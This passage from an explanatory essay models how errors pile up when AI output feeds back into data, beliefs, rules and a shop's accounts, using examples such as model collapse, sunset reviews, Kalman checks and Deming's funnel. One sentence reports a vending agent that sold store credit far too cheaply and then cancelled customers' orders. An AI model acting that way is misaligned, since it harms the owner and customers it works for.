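The simplest case is a model that learns a bell curve. Say the true curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation, or width, of 1. The first model sees 100 real examples and takes their average as the centre, which will typically be wrong by 1/√100, or 0.1. The second model sees 100 examples drawn from the first model's curve, so it inherits the first model's error and adds a new one of about the same size. If the width stays at 1, then

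centre(i) = centre(i−1) + eᵢ,

which is a random walk. After 100 generations the centre is typically off by 0.1 × √100 = 1, the full width of the original curve, even though no model favoured either direction.

In practice each model also has to estimate the width, and errors in that estimate multiply. Each generation multiplies the variance, which is the width squared, by a random factor that averages 1, as happened to the shop's capital when its gains and losses were equally likely. The expected variance never changes, but the median shrinks. After 100 generations of 100 examples each, the median width is about 0.6 of the original. If the centre hasn't moved, values more than two original widths away from it become rarer, falling from about 1 in 22 examples to about 1 in 1,100. The narrowing also shortens the steps of the random walk, so in most histories the centre eventually settles in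 the wrong place.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on discarding the old data. If developers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it, the error stays within a limit.

The bell curve shows why, again with the width fixed at 1. With i batches of equal size, the fitted centre is the average of all of them. The i−1 older batches average centre(i−1). The model drew the newest batch from a curve with that same centre, so the batch's average is centre(i−1) + eᵢ. Therefore

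centre(i) = [(i−1)·centre(i−1) + centre(i−1) + eᵢ] / i = centre(i−1) + eᵢ/i.

Each new error now counts for only 1/i of its size. If s is the standard deviation of one error, the variance after n batches is

s² · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

When each batch replaces the last, every term in the bracket is 1, so the sum is n and grows without limit. When the terms are 1/i², each one after the first is smaller than 1/(i−1) − 1/i. For example, 1/4 is less than 1 − 1/2, and 1/9 is less than 1/2 − 1/3. Those differences add up to 1 − 1/n, so the whole bracket, including its first term of 1, stays below 2. Its limit is π²/6, about 1.645, which is also the limit in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. The spread therefore never exceeds about 1.28s.

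Every faulty example stays in the collection, so retention is still 1. The limit exists only because new errors have less and less effect. The share of red balls in a Pólya urn converges for the same reason.

Keeping the data controls bias less well. Suppose every model's output is also too high by b. The error from bias then grows by b/i with each batch, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, although it grows very slowly. In this table the first batch is real data and models produce the rest:

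| Batches | Noise if each batch replaces the last | Noise if all batches stay | Bias if each batch replaces the last | Bias if all batches stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2s | 1.24s | 9b | 1.9b |
| 100 | 10s | 1.28s | 99b | 4.2b |
| 1,000 | 31.6s | 1.28s | 999b | 6.5b |

These figures assume equal batches. If each new batch of model-written text is as large as all the earlier ones combined, it makes up half of the collection, and the bias grows by b/2 each time. The noise still stays within a limit, because larger batches have smaller random errors. For anyone who relies on kept data to prevent collapse, the biases that models share are therefore a bigger concern than their random mistakes. Drawing text from several companies' models removes only the biases that differ, and Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer.

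The supply of human writing may also shrink. According to a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, AI is reducing participation in online communities where people answer one another's questions.

### Retraining within a social network

People also repeat what AI systems tell them, so a model can learn its own mistakes from text that people wrote. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop with two quantities, the average distortion in what people believe (e) and the distortion in what the AI produces (q). In the long run, these change as follows:

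e(t+1) = (1−δ) · [(1−μ)·α·e(t) + μ·(1−κ)·q(t)]

q(t+1) = γ·q(t) + (1−γ)·e(t)

People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Resharing and ranking multiply the distortion in what they hear from one another by α, and a regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's distortion. Checking and forgetting then remove a share δ of the total distortion. Each new AI model learns from old data, with weight γ, and from what people currently believe.

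To see when errors die out, start both distortions at 1. After one period, e equals

(1−δ) · [(1−μ)·α + μ·(1−κ)].

If this number is below 1, people's beliefs become less distorted. The AI's new distortion is an average of its old distortion and people's, so it moves toward theirs, and both eventually reach zero. If the number is above 1, both distortions grow without limit in the model.

This condition doesn't include γ, the weight on old data. A larger fixed γ slows the loop but can't turn growing errors into shrinking ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' limit depends on the weight of new data falling from one generation to the next, and here that weight is constant.

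Bos and Bosi's equations imply that a society that would be stable without AI needs no filtering, however much AI it uses. The paper concludes instead that such a society needs more filtering as its use of AI grows. With no filtering (κ = 0), stability requires a weighted average of α(1−δ) and 1−δ to be below 1. The first is below 1 in any society that would be stable without AI, and the second is always below 1, so their average is too. The paper's formula for the minimum κ does rise with μ in this case, but its value is always negative, which the paper counts as zero.

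Filtering matters in the model only if people would amplify errors without limit even without AI, and in that case, relying more on AI makes the problem smaller. With δ = 0.1 and α = 1.2, the regulator has to filter 69% of the AI's distortion when people get a tenth of their information from AI, and none when they get half. This happens because the model assumes that people amplify what they hear from one another by a factor of α but don't amplify the AI's output.

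The equations do imply that retraining makes errors last longer, because the AI keeps reproducing errors that people would otherwise have forgotten. With δ = 0.1 and α = 1, a society without AI keeps 90% of its distortion each period, so half is gone in under seven periods. If people get half their information from an unfiltered AI whose training gives old data a weight of 0.9, long-run retention rises to 98.4% and the half-life to about 44 periods. Bos and Bosi also find that local errors fade more slowly where people listen mainly to others like themselves, though the condition for stability doesn't change.

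Bos and Bosi's model has no random errors, so it describes what happens to an existing distortion, not how noise builds up. It also measures distortion as a distance from the truth, without direction. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and half of people put it at 40% and the other half at 60%. An AI trained on everyone's estimates could learn the right figure, because the errors cancel in the average. In the model's equations, the AI would instead learn from people's average distance from the truth, as if everyone were wrong in the same direction.

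## What limits the spread: review, expiry and independent judgement

The owner of a stock can shrink each error before it enters, limit how long it stays, or measure the stock and move it back towards the right level. Shrinking the errors slows the spread's growth, but only the other two can stop it.

### Several answers before one decision

Suppose the shop asks its AI system four times each week how much to reinvest, and the errors in the four answers are independent. Averaging the answers halves the noise from £100 to £50, following the 1/E rule for variance that Hägele and colleagues confirmed. After 100 weeks the spread is £500 instead of £1,000. The spread still grows with the square root of time and reaches £1,000 after 400 weeks.

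The shop has to average the answers before it spends the money, while the owner can still discard a bad one without loss. If the shop spends £400 first and three more answers then show that this was too little, the owner has to make a second purchase to correct it, and the shop may already have lost sales. Some decisions can't be corrected at all, such as when a rejected applicant takes another job or a shop runs out of cash and closes.

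Correlated errors limit the gain from averaging. If a model's repeated answers have an error correlation of 0.4, averaging any number of them can't cut the typical error by more than 37%. Using different companies' models may not help much more. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, which would cut the typical error by 16%.

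Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant quirk. If a seaside branch has a quirk of £10 a week, halving the noise means the accumulated error from the quirk matches that from the noise after 25 weeks instead of 100. The branch stays closer to its plan, but a larger share of its remaining error comes from the quirk, which accumulates fastest.

A firm could instead have a second model repeat each yes-or-no judgement, and send only the disagreements to a person. If the two models are equally accurate, the share of the first model's mistakes that the second gets right is

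(1 − r) · accuracy.

If a second model checks the first and a person reviews only the cases where they disagree, the person will miss the mistakes that both models make. With an accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, the figures for three leading models, even a person who is always right would review about 6% of all cases and catch only 40% of the first model's mistakes. If the errors were independent, the person would review 15% of cases and catch 92% of the mistakes. The shared mistakes enter the stock with the second model's apparent confirmation.

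### Expiry dates

If every entry drops out of a stock after L periods, the stock contains only the last L errors. Even if nobody finds the mistakes, the spread stops growing at σ√L and the effect of a bias stops growing at Lb.

Lawmakers apply the idea through sunset provisions. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) defines one as a date on which a law, agency or programme expires unless lawmakers formally renew it. Renewal can carry a mistake over, however. Suppose lawmakers renew a share q of expiring rules unchanged, whether or not the rules are mistaken. The average rule then lasts

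L · (1 + q + q² + …) = L/(1−q),

and the spread levels off at σ√(L/(1−q)). With a 12-year limit and no renewals, that is 3.5 times the noise in one year's new rules. If lawmakers renew nine rules in ten, the average rule lasts 120 years, and the spread levels off at 11 times that noise. How much a sunset provision protects the law therefore depends on what happens at the review.

### What sunset reviews change

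Texas has one of the longest records of sunset review. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law closes each agency on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date, the commission's staff study the agency, the commission hears the public and recommends changes, and legislators decide.

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 for every 100 reviews, and another 54, about 9 for every 100, by merging them or moving their work elsewhere.

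These rates understate the effect of the reviews, because legislators usually keep an agency and amend its law. They have enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, though the commission is counting its own successes, and an enacted recommendation isn't necessarily a corrected mistake. Some bodies also can't be abolished through a review, including nine of the 12 reviewed in 2024–25, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025).

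A review in 2018–19 cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. The commission found that the laws behind them had barely changed since 1935, even though the sunset process had been running for four decades.

In Australia, most federal regulations lapse after ten years. Agencies should review each one beforehand and then remake it, ask for a deferral or repeal it, according to guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025). The lawyer Stephen Argument, in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset?*, quotes an official review of the system's early results. Of 2,024 regulations and similar instruments listed for expiry, 413 lapsed, agencies repealed 340, and new versions replaced 462. So 37% disappeared without a replacement, a much higher rate than in Texas. Some may already have been obsolete, in which case removing them corrected little.

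A replacement can also repeat the old text. In March 2017 a minister remade a maritime safety code of more than 200 pages nine days before it was due to expire. The content was unchanged because a working group was still reviewing the code. An AI system that drafted replacements by editing the expiring text could keep many of the old mistakes, however strict the deadline.

Governments can also exempt important rules from expiry. In 2016 the Australian government exempted its entire migration regulations, so they no longer lapse if nobody renews them. It still required a review every ten years, but nobody had to publish the result or change the rules because of it. The minister argued that remaking the regulations would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders. He also said that regular amendments kept the regulations up to date. Stephen Argument, who was then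 advising the Senate committee that examined the exemption, thinks these claims conflict, since up-to-date regulations should be cheap to remake.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary Israeli laws it describes did expire, contrary to the common belief that lawmakers nearly always renew them. But its findings challenge the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which covers all 50 American states, finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, but it doesn't show whether the states removed mistaken rules or good ones.

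The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* links the adoption of sunset provisions to a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. It is hard to attribute an effect that large to a review timetable, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. The gains also taper off after about five years. The suggested explanation, that the first reviews clear a backlog and agencies then learn how to survive them, is plausible.

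Sunset provisions may even lead legislatures to enact more mistaken laws. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that laws with an expiry date are more likely to pass.

### What credit files forget

Expiry removes accurate entries along with mistaken ones. American credit bureaus delete a bankruptcy after seven years if the debtor filed under a plan to repay part of the debt (Chapter 13), and after ten years if the debtor gave up assets instead (Chapter 7). In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016) used this difference to measure the effect of deletion, comparing people whose record disappeared after seven years with people whose record stayed.

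Deletion raised credit scores by nine points immediately. Within three years it raised people's credit card limits by $1,328, from an average of $2,784. But the deleted bankruptcies were real and still helped predict missed payments. Among people with similar earlier credit scores, those with a recently deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than people who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%.

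The same record was almost useless to employers. Among people in the same industry with similar starting pay, it barely predicted who would still have the same job three years later. Removing it from credit files therefore deprives lenders of some useful information, but employers of very little.

A sensible time limit therefore depends on how informative an entry still is for the decision at hand. If an AI system's rating of a freelancer is mostly noise, clients lose little useful information when it is deleted early. Even for ordinary credit records, time limits differ widely between countries. Dobbie and colleagues give limits of three years for most bad marks in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and 15 in Brazil.

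### Checking the level

The shop owner can't bring the cash back to plan by deleting old entries, but can measure the cash and correct it, as a navigation computer uses magnetometers to correct its heading.

Suppose each week's decision adds an error of typically £100, which is a variance of 1 when errors are measured in units of £100. Every week the owner also counts the equipment and goods and compares them with the plan. The count is typically £200 out, a variance of 4. It is less precise than a single week's decision, but it measures the whole accumulated gap.

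Let P be the variance of the stock's error before a check, and K the share of the measured gap that the owner closes. Afterwards a share 1 − K of the old error remains, and a share K of the count's error has entered the stock. These two errors are independent, so

variance after the check = (1−K)² · P + K² · 4.

This is smallest when K = P/(P+4), which makes it 4P/(P+4). The next week's decision adds 1. In the long run the variance before each check stops changing, so

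P = 4P/(P+4) + 1

P² − P − 4 = 0

P = (1 + √17)/2 ≈ 2.56.

Each check reduces the spread from £160 to £125, leaving a variance of about 1.56. Without checks, the variance after 100 weeks would be 100 and the spread would be £1,000.

The best value of K here is 0.39, so the owner should close only 39% of the gap that the count shows. Closing all of it would replace the stock's error with the count's, leaving a variance of 4 after each check. Weighing a new measurement against an existing record in this way is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to guide aircraft and spacecraft.

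Less frequent checks also stop the growth. If checks are m weeks apart, decisions add a variance of m between them, and P satisfies P² − mP − 4m = 0.

| Weeks between checks | Share of the measured gap to close | Spread before each check | Spread after each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | £160 | £125 |
| 4 | 62% | £254 | £157 |
| 10 | 77% | £361 | £175 |
| 52 | 93% | £747 | £193 |

The owner doesn't need to know which of the year's 52 decisions were wrong, because one count measures their combined effect.

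Checks also limit the effect of a consistent bias. If the system reinvests £20 too much every week and checks remove 39% of the excess each week, the excess levels off at about £51, because 39% of £51 is about £20. Without checks, it would reach £2,000 after 100 weeks.

### When the checker shares the mistake

These results depend on a check whose errors are independent of the model's and average zero. Suppose the checker, like the model, gives too much weight to summer trade and thinks a seaside branch needs £300 more equipment than it does. Each weekly check then closes 39% of the distance to the wrong target, so less than 1% is left after ten weeks. The branch now has about £300 too much equipment, but the checks show it to be on plan. Checking more often would only bring the branch to the wrong target sooner.

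The damage is greater if the checker reviews each decision without counting the stock. Suppose a second copy of the model calculates how much the branch should reinvest each week and gets £510 on average instead of £500. It will approve a reinvestment of £510 every time, and after 400 weeks the branch will be £4,000 over, the same as without a checker. The copy can help remove noise, because some of its scatter is independent, but it can't detect a quirk that it shares.

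A human checker who sees the model's figure first may also lose independence and shift their own estimate towards it, much as later courts in a cascade follow earlier ones. The owner would then see close agreement, conclude that the check was precise and give it too much weight. The checker can reduce this risk by writing down a figure before seeing the model's.

### Deming's funnel

Correcting last week's error helps a stock but can make a flow worse. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes how W. Edwards Deming, a teacher of quality management, demonstrated the danger with a funnel and a marble. Someone drops the marble through the funnel, which is aimed at a target, marks where it lands, and then follows one of four rules for the next drop.

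The first rule is to leave the funnel alone. If each marble comes to rest a random distance e from the point below the funnel, and e has variance σ², the misses also have variance σ².

The second is to move the funnel by the opposite of the last miss. If a marble lands 3 cm to the right, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left. But the funnel was already aimed correctly and the miss was luck, so now the aim is 3 cm off. The next marble lands at

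new e − old e,

which has a variance of 2σ². Correcting every miss has doubled the variance and made the typical miss 41% larger.

Under the third rule, the funnel goes to the opposite side of the target from where the last marble landed, at the same distance. Each miss carries over in full with its direction reversed, so the marbles swing from side to side more and more widely. Under the fourth rule, the funnel goes directly above where the last marble landed. Each miss then equals the previous miss plus a new error, so the misses form a random walk. After 100 drops, the variance is 100σ² under either rule.

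People follow the fourth rule when they copy the latest result instead of the original target. Olsen gives the example of a worker who matches each item's colour to the previous item. The Deming Institute lists similar habits, such as using past spending to set new budgets. An AI system that drafts each rota by editing the last one does nearly the same.

The second rule shows why the owner needs to know whether an error is still present. Suppose the shop needs ten staff, has eight one week, and asks the system for two extra the next week. If the system overshoots by two, 14 people turn up. Compensating this way every week raises the typical staffing error from 2 to 2.8, because last week's error doesn't carry over into this week's rota.

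The same rule works for reinvestment. If the shop reinvests £100 too little one week and adds £100 to the next week's amount, it fills a gap that is still there. The stock is then never more than one week's error from its planned level, however long the system runs. But the weekly amounts vary more, and their standard deviation rises from £100 to £141.

Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, had a team of three students launch balls from a catapult. The limits of the catapult's normal variation were 11.1 inches apart when the students left its settings alone, and 28.1 inches apart when they could adjust the settings to try to hit a target. Shraim calculated the limits from the differences between consecutive launches. By that method, exactly reversing each miss should have widened them only about 1.7 times, so the students' adjustments probably added errors of their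 own. One team's launches are only a demonstration, however.

In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, MacGregor (1990) objects that control rarely increases variance in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. The two positions are compatible. When a process drifts, part of today's miss will still be there tomorrow, so correcting some of it helps. In the checking formula, the best K is large when the process drifts a lot compared with the measurement noise, and it falls towards zero when the process doesn't drift.

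Shraim recommends using a control chart to avoid reacting to luck. The chart marks a result as unusual if it lies more than about three standard deviations from the average, which happens by chance about once in 370 results when a stable process follows a bell curve. It is good at showing sudden faults, such as a launch in which the catapult slipped, but poor at showing a small quirk. With a bias a tenth the size of the noise, a chart of weekly decisions would raise an alarm about once in 350 weeks instead of once in 370. The owner would notice the quirk much sooner by counting the stock.

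### Auditing and undoing an agent's decisions

Public bodies have begun to include AI in routine reviews. The criteria for Texas sunset reviews now include whether an agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its work. But an agency on a 12-year cycle could make decisions for over 600 weeks between reviews. The Sunset Advisory Commission doesn't intervene in individual cases, so someone harmed by a wrong decision has to challenge it elsewhere.

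Checking a sample of decisions helps estimate the errors in a stock but leaves most of them there. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, ten of them seriously wrong, and an auditor reads 50 at random. There is a 60% chance that the auditor finds none of the ten errors, and on average 9.5 of them go unread. The audit is more useful if the auditor records the size and direction of every error found, because the owner can then estimate the agent's bias and subtract it from later decisions.

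How easily a decision can be undone, which engineers call rollback, depends on what has happened since. Suppose an agent edits the shop's accounts 20 times and turns a £400 invoice into £4,000 on the fifth edit. Restoring the version from before that edit removes the mistake but also the 15 edits that followed. Correcting only the invoice keeps those edits but doesn't undo anything the agent did because of the wrong figure, such as cancelling an order when cash seemed short. To find those decisions, the owner needs a log of what the agent did and what it read before each action.

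An agent's dealings with other people are harder to reverse. The Andon Labs vending agent that sold store credit far too cheaply later cancelled orders from the promotion, but it couldn't have recovered snacks customers had already eaten. A shop can hold large payments for a day, which gives the owner time to stop a mistake before it changes the shop's cash balance.

Nobody seems to have published how often organisations reverse their AI agents' decisions, or how long mistakes go unnoticed. Without those figures, an outsider can't estimate the retention of errors in an agent's work.

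### The price of correction

Checks take time, so the owner has to decide how often to make them. Suppose each count costs £100, and being £100 away from the plan costs the shop £2 a week, with the loss rising as the square of the gap. Counting every nine or ten weeks is then cheapest. If a count cost four times as much, £400, the best interval would only double, to about 20 weeks.

Correction also makes a stock less stable. In the example with weekly checks, the corrections have a standard deviation of £100, as large as the errors in the weekly decisions. A shop can absorb adjustments of that size, but when the stock is a set of rules, people have to adapt to every change, including those caused only by noise in the review. The Australian minister's concern for visa holders was partly about this, and courts value settled law for the same reason. A reviewer can reduce the disruption by leaving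 small gaps alone, but some real errors will then remain.

The hardest cases have no outside measure. An owner can count cash or compare an invoice with the supplier's copy, but can't look up the reputation a freelancer deserves. Sometimes people can create a measure. For example, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its AI system refused, accept some losses, and see how many repay. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes periodic reviews of a rule's costs and benefits after it takes effect, starting with a pilot study. Such reviews could show that the original forecasts were too optimistic, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a benefit.

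Where even that is impossible, an agency can have two teams draft the same rule from scratch, using different models or none. If the drafts conflict, at least one needs more work, but both teams may have made the same mistake even if the drafts agree.
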